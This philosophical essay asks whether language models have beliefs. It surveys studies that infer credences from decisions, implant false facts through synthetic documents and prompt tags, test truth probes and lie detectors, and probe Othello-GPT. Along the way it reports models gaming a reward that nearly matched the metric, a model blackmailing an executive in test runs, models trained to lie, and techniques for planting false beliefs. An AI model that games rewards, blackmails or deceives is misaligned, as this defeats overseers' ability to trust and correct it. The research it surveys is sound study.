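| Gain if the patient is ill | Right threshold | Average points from accepting | Predicted chance of accepting |
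|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.1 | 39% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.5 | 83% |
| 9 | 10% | 2.0 | 98% |
| 19 | 5% | 5.0 | over 99% |

With the same degree of belief, the model would accept the 4-point bet 21% of the time if it were wary of bets and switched only at 0.4. Under the equation, a model can therefore have a coherent belief and still respond inconsistently to equivalent questions.

In the experiment, nobody knew $z$ beforehand. Smolin and Wilder estimated the slopes and switching points from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred the likely values of $z$ from some of the model's answers and used those values to predict its other answers.

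### How well one number predicts

The researchers tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. In one test they predicted all thirteen decisions from the three probability judgments, and in another they predicted the judgments from the decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time (guessing would score 50%) and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models did much worse, and scores broadly rose with general ability.

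In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder fitted the equation to two of the three matched kinds of prompt and predicted answers to the third, or fitted it to two domains and predicted answers in the remaining one. They used a single slope and a single correction for all the matched prompts, with the instructed threshold built in. Predictions for the strongest models remained accurate even when both the domain and the kind of prompt were new, but those for weaker models became considerably less accurate. This transfer is better evidence of belief than the original fit, because fitting a separate curve to each prompt can hide a good deal of inconsistency.

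Simply asking for a probability measured belief well. For the best models, that one answer achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. Weaker models' stated probabilities contained less relevant information, and their switching points differed between equivalent prompts. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to act on the matching threshold. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since it could be risk aversion. The differences mostly disappeared in the strongest models.

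None of the sixteen prompts gave the models a reason to deceive, so these results don't establish that stated probabilities are reliable when a model has one. A model that lied carefully would also shift all its answers together, and the inferred $z$ would then be the degree of belief it was pretending to have.

### What makes the number a degree of belief

Smolin and Wilder point out that if the links between $z$ and the answers are flexible enough, a single number can encode any behaviour. For example, the first thirteen binary digits of $z$ could be the thirteen decisions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each of the $2^{13} = 8192$ possible patterns then has a value of $z$. But a number just below one half begins 0.0111 and one half begins 0.1000, so two almost equal values of $z$ would produce opposite answers to every question, and nobody would call such a number a degree of belief.

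The restrictions that exclude such codes come from decision theory. Yamin and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, proved that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for a stated probability to account for an agent's choices, if the agent roughly maximises expected utility:

- The chance of choosing an action has to rise or fall steadily with the probability, as the positive slopes ensure.
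- Once we know the probability, the choice must tell us nothing more about the true outcome.

Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 20% chance of disease but screens one group more often, and more of that group turns out to have the disease. The model must have used information in its decision that its stated probability left out, which violates the second condition. In medical diagnosis tasks, Yamin and colleagues found that stated probabilities often failed this condition, though only slightly in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder applied the same check to their inferred $z$ and found that capable models' decisions contained little information that $z$ left out, below 5% on their relative measure.

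Quine's linguist also had to go beyond the evidence, by supplying analytical hypotheses that divide sentences into words. Decision theory plays a similar role here, but the linguist could always rescue the part manual by retranslating something else, whereas the restricted equation can fail, and it fits weak models badly. Decision theory specifies what a degree of belief would have to do, and the data show how closely a model's answers meet that requirement.

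Quine's problem also applies to the scale of $z$. Suppose a second interpreter doubles the odds of every degree of belief, so that 0.3 becomes 0.46, and also assumes that the model minds losing a point twice as much as it likes gaining one. The right threshold for accepting the 4-point bet then moves from 0.2 to 0.33. The predicted chance of accepting is still 83%, and the two interpreters' predictions match for every other bet too. The same trade-off between belief and desire left Karl's credence in rain undetermined.

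Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the model's stated probability equals $z$ on average. The second interpreter has to reply that the model outputs "30%" when its credence is 46%, and that it treats an instruction to screen at "at least 20%" as if the threshold were 33%. None of the sixteen answers refutes this if all the model's probability words shift by the same rule. But if the history of "30%" gives the phrase its ordinary meaning in the model's output, this interpretation implies that the model misstates its beliefs and misreads its instructions by exactly matching amounts. The principle of charity would rule that out, but the behaviour alone does not.

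Two more elaborate versions of the equation also predicted about as well as the simple one across all nine models and three domains. One gave each case two hidden numbers, and the other replaced the straight-line link on the logit scale with a flexible curve. Smolin and Wilder sensibly kept the version that was easiest to interpret, but the data didn't establish that each case has only one hidden number.

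### Whether prediction is all there is to belief

Interpretationists would conclude from these results that models have beliefs. In the version of their view that Smolin and Wilder quote from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), attributing beliefs and desires to a system has to predict its actions well enough. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) summarises the view as requiring an interpretation to be accurate, powerful and simple enough to use. On this account, having beliefs just is being predictable in this way, so successful prediction isn't evidence of some further fact. Smolin and Wilder don't commit themselves to this view, and say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

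The phrase "well enough" allows borderline cases. Smolin and Wilder's scores rise gradually with ability, with no obvious point at which belief begins. An interpretationist can accept that some models have beliefs only to a degree.

A more common objection is that the view attributes beliefs to too many things. DeVita's examples in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* are the chess computer Deep Blue and a robot vacuum cleaner. We can explain what the vacuum does by saying it wants to clean the flat, but DeVita thinks this explanation doesn't describe anything real.

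A similar objection applies to inferring belief from the sixteen questions. A simple calculator could compute a patient's risk of kidney disease from factors such as age and blood pressure, then compare it with the threshold each question implies. Its answers would fit the equation almost perfectly, better than any language model's, but few people would say that it believes anything about the patient.

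In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett proposed a way to exclude such cases. For Bennett, an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals is genuine only if it unites behaviour that no single mechanical generalisation covers. A thermostat fails this test because one physical account covers everything the goal-based account covers. The risk calculator also fails, because one formula explains all its answers. A language model does better, because the same equation predicts its answers about patients, werewolves and surveys, and nobody knows a short mechanical rule that covers all three. But a network's weights define one enormous function, so Bennett's test depends on what we count as a single generalisation.

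Chalmers avoids the objection by calling the states that behaviour reveals quasi-beliefs, which needn't be real beliefs. DeVita objects that this makes the explanations hollow and may overlook states that are rich but unlike ours. DeVita would instead describe a system's information and outputs in neutral terms and attach a certainty between 0 and 1 to anything that resembles belief. That certainty would be very close to Smolin and Wilder's $z$, and its scale would still have to be settled.

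If the two scales predict the model's behaviour equally well, the tie is a harder problem for an interpretationist than for someone who thinks that a belief is an internal state. The interpretationist can say that the model's credence is indeterminate between 0.3 and 0.46, or choose the simpler scale. Choosing the simpler scale makes the credence depend partly on which description people find easier to use, though that may be tolerable when the descriptions differ only in scale.

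In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein note that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's response. They consider this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. Smolin and Wilder's evidence weakens this threat for the strongest models, at least for single decisions about a stated event. Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that each session could involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires.

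### The model, the instance or the persona

Smolin and Wilder tested this suggestion. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had a model reason about how likely the event was and kept five different pieces of reasoning. They then ran the model five times from the end of each piece, asking for a probability. If the belief depended only on the weights, the probability shouldn't depend on which piece of reasoning a run started from.

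In tests of Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, shared reasoning typically accounted for about half the variation in answers to the same case. The other half arose after the branches had split, partly because each run could reason further before giving its number. A belief that belongs to a conversation can therefore keep changing as the conversation continues. In a larger version of the test with all sixteen prompts, answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning. Answers from different branches still helped predict one another, so copies of a model tend to have similar beliefs before they start reasoning.

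Philosophers have proposed several candidates for the believer. The first four in the table are from Chalmers's classification, which Beckmann and Butlin review.

| Candidate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| The model, meaning its design and weights | It behaves very differently in different contexts and doesn't change during a conversation. |
| The hardware | Several machines may process one conversation, and one machine may process many. |
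| The virtual instance, meaning one model running in one conversation | A service may switch models partway through. |
| The thread, meaning the conversation and whatever models continue it | One believer may be spread over several models. |
| A persona, meaning a character that the model adopts | One conversation can contain several, and the same one can recur in others. |

Chalmers favours the thread. Goldstein similarly says, in a comment on pauldfr's blog, that he and Lederman treat each conversation as its own agent. He thinks much talk of personas comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs for the whole model.

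Birch rejects all of these candidates except perhaps the hardware, because he thinks that only the transcript and the similar weights connect one step of a conversation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also stores the results of its earlier processing and retrieves them for every new token. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such connections, each a list of 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the virtual instance is the best of the first four candidates. But a computer could use the transcript and the weights to recalculate everything the model stores. Their reply therefore works only if using the earlier results is enough to connect the steps, whether or not those results contain anything new.

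Beckmann and Butlin also take personas seriously, and add two candidates that tie a persona to an instance or to a model. Their evidence includes experiments in which a model trained to write insecure code began to behave like a broadly "evil" character in unrelated situations. Researchers have also found directions in a model's activations that correspond to such characters. An investigator could use Smolin and Wilder's method to infer $z$ for the same patient while the model plays different characters. If the answers were coherent within each character and differed between characters, the persona would be a better predictor than the conversation alone.

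It would still be unclear whether the persona's beliefs were the model's. *Fictionalism about Personas* (2026) distinguishes three views. A realist thinks the model has the persona's mental states, a simulationist thinks the model simulates the persona, and a fictionalist thinks the model generates a fictional character. The Werewolf prompts raise this problem because they present a player's secret role and private evidence as the model's own. The inferred number might be the model's degree of belief that Jamie is a werewolf or the degree of belief it writes for the player, and both readings predict the same sixteen answers.

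### A degree of belief about what?

Smolin and Wilder measure how strongly a model believes something, and use the prompt to determine what the belief is about. Every medical question names chronic kidney disease, so they treat $z$ as a degree of belief about kidney disease. But a model could give sixteen perfectly coherent answers even if it confused kidney disease with heart disease, or judged only how ill each patient looked.

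An investigator could expose such confusions by asking the same sixteen questions about heart disease and checking whether the inferred numbers for the two diseases diverge when a profile includes evidence of only one. This applies Carnap's method to degrees of belief instead of yes-or-no answers. It would distinguish kidney disease from heart disease, but it wouldn't rule out a systematic swap in what all the words refer to.

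## False facts implanted in a model

Smolin and Wilder had to infer a model's degree of belief from its answers alone. Researchers who try to implant a belief at least know which belief they intended. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe falsehoods, for example that professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. They then measured "belief depth", or how closely an implanted fact behaves like something the model learned in its original training.

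Knowing which false claim a model was trained to believe doesn't settle what it ended up believing. A model that says cakes bake at 450 °F may believe that they do. It may instead believe only that this is true according to some text, such as its prompt, and answer as we answer questions about a novel. Or it may believe that this is what to say here, perhaps because its instructions seem to call for it. In all three cases it would tell a user to set the oven to 450 °F.

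### Three ways to implant a fact

Slocum and colleagues wrote 24 facts and sorted them into four grades by how hard they thought each would be to implant. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends.

| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law. |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
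| Event before the cutoff | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution. |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | In December 2024, Assad's government crushed an uprising in Syria. |

The cake fact counts as egregious, though it is a much smaller error than the one about gravity. For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. They compared three ways of implanting it, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta:

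- Prompting: Claude wrote 20 sets of instructions designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- Direct editing: an algorithm altered the weights in one layer so that the phrase about the best temperature for cakes led to "450 °F" instead of "350 °F".
- Synthetic document training: a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as textbooks and news articles, that supported the fact. The researchers trained the model on these and on an equal number of ordinary web pages.

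The documents for each fact totalled about 20 million tokens. Models typically began to accept a fact after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and more documents helped them accept egregious facts.

### Cakes at 450 °F in three tests

The researchers first tested whether a model would use the fact in tasks only distantly related to it. For the false fact about baking cakes, they asked for smart oven code, advice on temperature safety in commercial bakeries, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The last question doesn't mention baking temperatures, but they affect how long ovens last. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompted models and document-trained models usually applied their implanted facts, although they did so less in practical tasks when the fact was egregious. Direct editing mostly failed, often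 changing one consequence of a fact but not the others.

Chalmers's example of Fred and the tidy bachelor suggests that training may have changed what the model means by "450 °F" rather than what it believes about cakes. If "450 °F" had become the model's name for the ordinary baking temperature, the model would expect ordinary wear on the ovens. A maintenance budget that allows for hotter ovens would count against this interpretation.

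The second test was whether models would keep the belief when challenged. The researchers told models that someone had just trained them on something false, and that they should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked models to find the errors in a passage that agreed with the implanted fact, and had Claude argue against the fact over four turns. Models trained on documents kept most of their implanted beliefs, except some that were egregiously false, while prompted models often abandoned theirs.

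Slocum and colleagues also implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and told it to examine its knowledge critically. In one response about cakes, it acknowledged that 350 °F was common advice but still settled on 450 °F. Up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference, and the model changed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. This is weaker evidence of conviction than it seems because, as the researchers point out, training models to reason may not teach them to question what they already believe. The extra reasoning may therefore never have tested the belief.

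For the third test, the researchers trained a truth probe, which uses the network's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. They trained it on 200 simple statements about what kind of thing something is, then applied it to pairs of answers, such as 350 °F and 450 °F. An implanted fact passed if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Most facts passed, whether the researchers had implanted them through prompting or documents. All the facts that failed were egregious, the grade that includes the claim about cakes.

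In a stricter version of this test, the researchers looked for anything that distinguished implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, then searched for any weighted sum of activations that separated the two on topics left out of the search. The one they found identified most of the false facts, but it missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

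A detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieves the implanted facts. When Slocum and colleagues broke this stricter probe down into features, some features responded to "what if" scenarios, which suggests that the model represented some implanted facts somewhat like suppositions. But other features responded to whether something was normal or conventional. The synthetic documents used words like "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have partly detected the documents' style.

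### Where the tests disagree

The model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, and the law also affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a passage stating the law, it could identify the law as false. A belief that gravity follows an inverse-cube law explains the first two results, but all three can be explained by a belief that the inverse-cube law is the one to use in calculations. The model might also have two conflicting beliefs and use one or the other depending on the question, as people sometimes do.

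The ordinary truth probe also disagreed with the behaviour of prompted models. It classified the prompted falsehoods as true, although the models often retracted them as soon as they were told to think again. A model could therefore pass the probe while believing only that $p$ is true according to the prompt. When the researchers added the instruction to think again before reading the activations, the probe's support for the false facts fell more in prompted models than in document-trained ones.

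Slocum and colleagues told a model that had not been trained on a false fact to pretend the fact was true. It gave the false answer to ordinary questions but did badly when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm, it abandoned subtle false facts and false events dated before its training cutoff much more often than models trained on documents asserting them. This is some of the best evidence that training on the documents did more than teach the models what to say.

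The researchers also put a warning at the top of every training document that it was synthetic and false. The warnings weakened only the egregious beliefs. Training still implanted the more plausible facts, even though the untrained model could tell, if asked, that such documents were untrustworthy. When the researchers instead trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend, it stopped asserting the false facts once they removed the instruction. So it seems that a model can learn to say $p$ as part of a pretence without coming to believe it, but that labelling $p$ as false isn't enough to produce this.

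Giving up a belief doesn't always show that it was shallow. Models trained on documents to believe a false fact often abandoned it after a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth. But a model without this training was about as likely to abandon a true belief when the search returned a detailed account of the falsehood.

### One model for any fact

Synthetic document training requires a new training run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to treat whatever appears in a special tag in its prompt as its own knowledge. Each main training example was a false fact in the tag, followed by a document that assumed it was true. The model learned to predict the document. The researchers then put new facts in the tag and asked the model about them.

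The main measure, the belief rate, is the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt in either the answer or the model's written reasoning. A response that begins "The provided facts say" counts as a failure. The table gives the rates for simple questions put to Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Distinct facts in training | Belief rate on new facts |
|---|---|
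| None | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

After the first hundred facts, each tenfold increase in the number of facts added about 0.1 to the rate. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after 100 training facts and about 0.6 after 4,000. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, acted on the tagged facts about 90% of the time, but it acted on them without mentioning their source at most 20% of the time. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that the model was mostly following the tag.

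The measure excludes models that openly report what the prompt says, but it may also exclude some genuine beliefs. Someone who learns an election result from a newspaper can believe it and still cite the newspaper. This matters most for events after the training cutoff, because the model has no other information about them. These events were among the easiest facts to implant with documents, but the model with the tag tended to attribute them to the prompt.

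The model asserted the tagged facts less consistently when challenged. In one test, a user asked whether the model was sure, then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. The trained model still asserted the fact after both objections in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Models trained on documents about a single fact kept asserting it more often.

The researchers put in the tag that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995, then told a small model that Apple's own history gives Cupertino in 1976. In one of the more inventive defences, the model replied that the confusion came from a rebranding of the Cupertino headquarters in 2006. Quine thought that people could protect any statement in this way. The answer also shows that implanting one false belief usually produces others. Models trained on documents about one false fact became more willing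 to accept that invented rivers, companies and minerals were real. They gave these an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.01 for the original model.

### Signs of "false" in the activations

Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether the model internally treated the tagged facts as false. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activations into words, and counted how many of the top ten words at each layer meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken" in English or Chinese. The table gives the average counts just after the model read the fact.

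| Model | Fact in the tag | Average count |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

The model trained to believe the tag showed almost no sign of distinguishing false facts from true ones. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave similar results, so the lens hadn't just stopped working. This counts against the idea that the model recognises $p$ as false and says it anyway. But the model could still believe that $p$ is true according to the tag, because we can say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without thinking "false".

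There are two other reasons for caution. Training also reduced the count of signs of "false" from 1.74 to about 0.3 for plainly false statements that were in the prompt but outside the tag, so the model may have become less critical of its prompt in general. Before any further training, a fact's count didn't predict whether the model would defend it against objections (correlation 0.03).

### Training against the measure

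The model sometimes still mentioned the tag, so Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that earn a reward. They rewarded the model when it acted on the fact and never named the tag or the prompt as the source. Belief rates rose further, and on some tests they matched those of document training. The share of facts that the model still asserted after two objections rose to 55%.

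The researchers warn that the later scores are harder to trust because the reward was almost the same as the belief rate. The model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the facts any more than before. The researchers' failed attempts show how this can happen. In one run, the belief rate reached 1.0 after the model had almost stopped writing out its reasoning, so there was little text in which it could mention the tag. With another version of the reward, 17% of the responses that earned it did not show genuine belief.

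The lens is useful here because the reward didn't depend on it. After the reinforcement learning, the model tended to defend facts less often if they had more signs of "false" (correlation −0.37). This modestly supports the idea that the two measures track something in common.

Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believes implanted facts about its own situation, which are the facts safety researchers would most like to implant. They put the 27-billion-parameter model in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive, and used the tag to tell it that the scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs, compared with 13 of 120 without the tagged fact, and they didn't regard this as a clear difference.

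### What each test can exclude

The table lists what each test counts against if a model passes it, and some of the possibilities that remain besides belief in $p$.

| Test passed | Counts against | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Uses $p$ in distant tasks | A memorised sentence, or a new meaning for "450 °F" | "$p$ according to this text"; "$p$ is what to say here" |
| Keeps $p$ when told to doubt it | "$p$ according to the prompt"; "$p$ is what to say until someone objects" | "$p$ is what to say, even if someone objects" |
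| Never mentions the tag | An open report of what the prompt says | "$p$ according to the prompt", left unstated |
| Passes the ordinary truth probe | A representation like that of simple falsehoods | "$p$ according to the prompt"; "$p$ is widely said" |
| Escapes the search for any difference | A simple internal mark that sets $p$ apart from known truths | A more complicated mark, or one in another layer |
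| Shows no signs of "false" | "$p$ is false, but say it" | "$p$ according to this text" |

Together the tests exclude more than any one of them does. If the model has only learned a policy about what to say, that policy can't be "say $p$ here". It has to be "say $p$ and act on it in any task, whoever objects and whatever harm it does". An interpretationist would say that a model with that policy believes $p$. Someone who thinks a belief is an internal state could still deny this, but would have to explain what the model's internal state lacks.

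### Truth probes and what people widely say

Researchers usually train truth probes on statements that are uncontroversially true or false, such as those naming a country's capital. Most writing that mentions these facts gets them right. A probe that detects whether a statement is widely said would therefore classify these statements as well as one that detects what the model takes to be true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the notion of truth that researchers have found in models as consistency with most of the examples in the training data.

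Synthetic document training implants $p$ by training the model on text that asserts $p$ thousands of times. If the probe then classifies $p$ as true, the model may believe $p$ or may only have registered that many documents assert it. Implanted facts therefore don't separate these two possibilities, though they seem ideal for it because the model's belief is supposed to differ from what people generally say. Adding a warning to the documents doesn't help, since they still assert $p$ just as often.

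In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann examined two early kinds of truth probe, one trained on labelled statements and one that needed no labels, and found that both failed to generalise in very basic ways. They argued that such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if models do have beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), they proposed four requirements for an internal state to count as representing belief. It should be accurate about things we expect the model to know, coherent across logically related statements, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output.

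Recent probes are fairly accurate. *Social Priors* (2026) applied one to 15 models, including some that researchers had trained to accept false descriptions of the world. In every model, a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one at least 94% of the time. But when the threshold let through only 1% of false statements, the probe typically classified just half of the true ones as true. The paper also describes a coherence check, in which negating a statement should lower its score if the model accepts it and raise its score if the model rejects it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) identifies three flawed assumptions behind existing probes and replaces the choice between true and false with a classifier that has more than two categories.

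Role-play can make a model say things it would not normally say. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what its ordinary assistant character consistently says when it has no incentive to lie, and tests whether probes can detect that belief while the model plays a character who disagrees. This definition is practical, but it uses behaviour to decide what the model believes, which is what the probe was meant to check. The researchers also discard questions that the assistant gets wrong. In the remaining cases, the default belief is always true and usually widely stated, so the test can't show whether a probe is detecting the model's belief, the truth, or what people commonly say.

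Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used historical characters such as Darwin. They compared falsehoods that a character would have accepted, such as that a luminous ether carries light, with falsehoods on the same topics that the character would have rejected. They scaled the probe so that known falsehoods averaged 0 and known truths averaged 1. They also tested whether the model would defend a false claim when challenged, and whether it would reason from it. For comparison, they tested a model that had become broadly malicious after training on bad medical advice on other falsehoods, including denials of historical atrocities. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

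| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| More thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first row suggests that the probe doesn't simply track what the model is about to say, since the model played its characters fluently while the scores barely moved. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to detect which falsehoods a character would accept, and its direction in the activations was almost unrelated to the truth probe's. The second and third rows show that two models can defend false claims about equally often even when the probe score has risen more than twice as much in one as in the other. In the role-play experiments, the model was more likely to defend individual claims with higher probe scores, but the correlation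 was only 0.21.

These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose prompts did lead the probe to classify falsehoods as true. However, Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model a character to play, while Slocum and colleagues gave it the most convincing case they could find for a single claim. A persuasive prompt may change what a model represents as true, even if the model represents a character's beliefs separately.

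Other results show that conversation can easily change a probe's reading. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that in dialogues with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe's reading followed whichever answer the model kept. It also cites an experiment in which one model's assertion changed another model's internal representation of whether a proposition was true. The models' beliefs may have changed, or the probe may have been tracking what the participants had agreed to say.

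*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) describes a harder test for lie detectors, built from 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Cooney checked the models' hidden beliefs by reading their written reasoning and testing whether the beliefs carried over to new tasks. When models were prompted to lie, detectors that used activations or output probabilities had worked better on more capable models, but they did much worse on these 13. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

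The hardest requirement for a probe to meet is that the model uses the representation the probe finds, because testing this takes an intervention. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* cites experiments in which changing the activations along a truth direction made models' answers more truthful, which is some evidence that the models use that direction. It also cites cases in which a model's answer disagreed with the truth value the direction encoded. In those cases the model may have been saying something it didn't believe, or the direction may have encoded something other than belief.

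## Reading and changing the board inside an Othello model

A truth probe may detect information in a model's activations that the model never uses. The most thorough tests of whether a model uses what a probe detects come from small networks that have learned the board game Othello. Researchers know the true position at every move, and they can change what the network encodes about one square and see which moves it then predicts. This work comes close to what Carnap called structure analysis.

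### A network trained on lists of moves

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which discs are black now.

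In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has the same design as a language model, but its vocabulary has only 60 words, one for each square that is empty at the start. Each game was a list of squares, with no rules or description of the board.

After training, the network's top-ranked next move was legal 99.99% of the time, compared with about 7% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another network on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves. Its top-ranked moves were still legal 99.98% of the time.

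The researchers then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A probe with an extra layer of its own, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, got 1.7% wrong at the model's best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained network, so the lower error depended on what the model had learned in training.

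### Changing one square

Li and colleagues next tested whether the network used the board state that the probe had decoded from its activations. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed, for instance from a white disc on E6 to a black one. Then they ran the rest of the network and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Each legal move it missed and each illegal move it predicted counted as one error.

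| Altered boards | Average errors without the change | Average errors with the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 that no legal play can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The second row is more impressive because no sequence of legal moves leads to these boards, so the network can't have memorised which moves follow them. The natural explanation is that it encodes the squares separately and computes the legal moves from their states, even for combinations absent from its training data.

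The result seems to hold for other networks too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board and encoded it in similar ways.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was essentially non-linear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a linear code in the same network by probing for whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, while a linear probe for "black", "white" and "empty" never did better than about 75%.

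Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions. For an occupied square, let $c$ be 1 if the disc is black and −1 if it is white, and let $p$ be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Then

$$m = p\,c, \qquad c = p\,m$$

To simplify, suppose the network encodes a disc on C4 by adding a vector $v$ to its activations if the disc is "mine" and subtracting it if the disc is "yours".

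| Disc on C4 | Player to move | "Black" | "Mine" | Effect on the activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | Black | true | true | $+v$ |
| black | White | true | false | $-v$ |
| white | Black | false | false | $-v$ |
| white | White | false | true | $+v$ |

A linear probe can read "mine" directly from $v$. To read "black", a probe has to multiply that reading by $p$, and a linear probe can only add. The more powerful probe could learn to approximate this multiplication, which explains how Li and colleagues recovered the colours.

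Nanda and colleagues used a much simpler method than Li and colleagues to change the board. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the current player's, they added the "mine" vector for that square at each layer. This gave 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the earlier method. Adding the "empty" vector to remove a disc gave only 0.02 errors.

Both methods successfully changed the model's moves, so the success of an intervention doesn't show that "mine" is the right description. On any single turn, changing a disc from white to black also changes whose disc it is, so both descriptions predict the same new moves. The evidence for "mine" comes from comparing turns. The same vector makes a disc count as black on Black's turn and as white on White's, so someone who thought it meant "black" would predict the wrong effect half the time. Nanda and colleagues also found parts of the network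 that attended only to the current player's earlier moves, or only to the opponent's, which fits the "mine" description.

A more direct test would copy the vector for one square from a position where it is Black's turn into one where it is White's. The model should then treat the disc as White's if the vector means "mine", and as Black's if it means "black". As with Carnap's question about the unicorn, the investigator has to choose a case where the two hypotheses lead to different predictions.

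"Black on Black's turns and white on White's" is true in exactly the same positions as "mine", so it is just a clumsier way to describe the vector's content. The vectors for all the squares, together with whose turn it is, determine the colour of every disc. So it can be true that the network as a whole keeps track of which discs are black, even if no single vector in it means "black".

### Harding's conditions

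These experiments fit an account of representation that Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, based on ideas that many philosophers of cognitive science share. On this account, a pattern of activations represents a property of a system's inputs if it meets three conditions:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
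- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible for the activations to be wrong about the property for a particular input.

Harding includes the third condition because representations should explain failures as well as successes. In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if BERT's internal state can be incorrect. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and leaves philosophers room to disagree about the details.

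Othello-GPT does well on all three. The probes and interventions provide evidence of information and use. After Li and colleagues changed E6, the activations encoded a black disc where the real game had a white one, and the network then predicted moves that were illegal in that game. Relative to the task of predicting legal moves, that counts as a mistake about E6.

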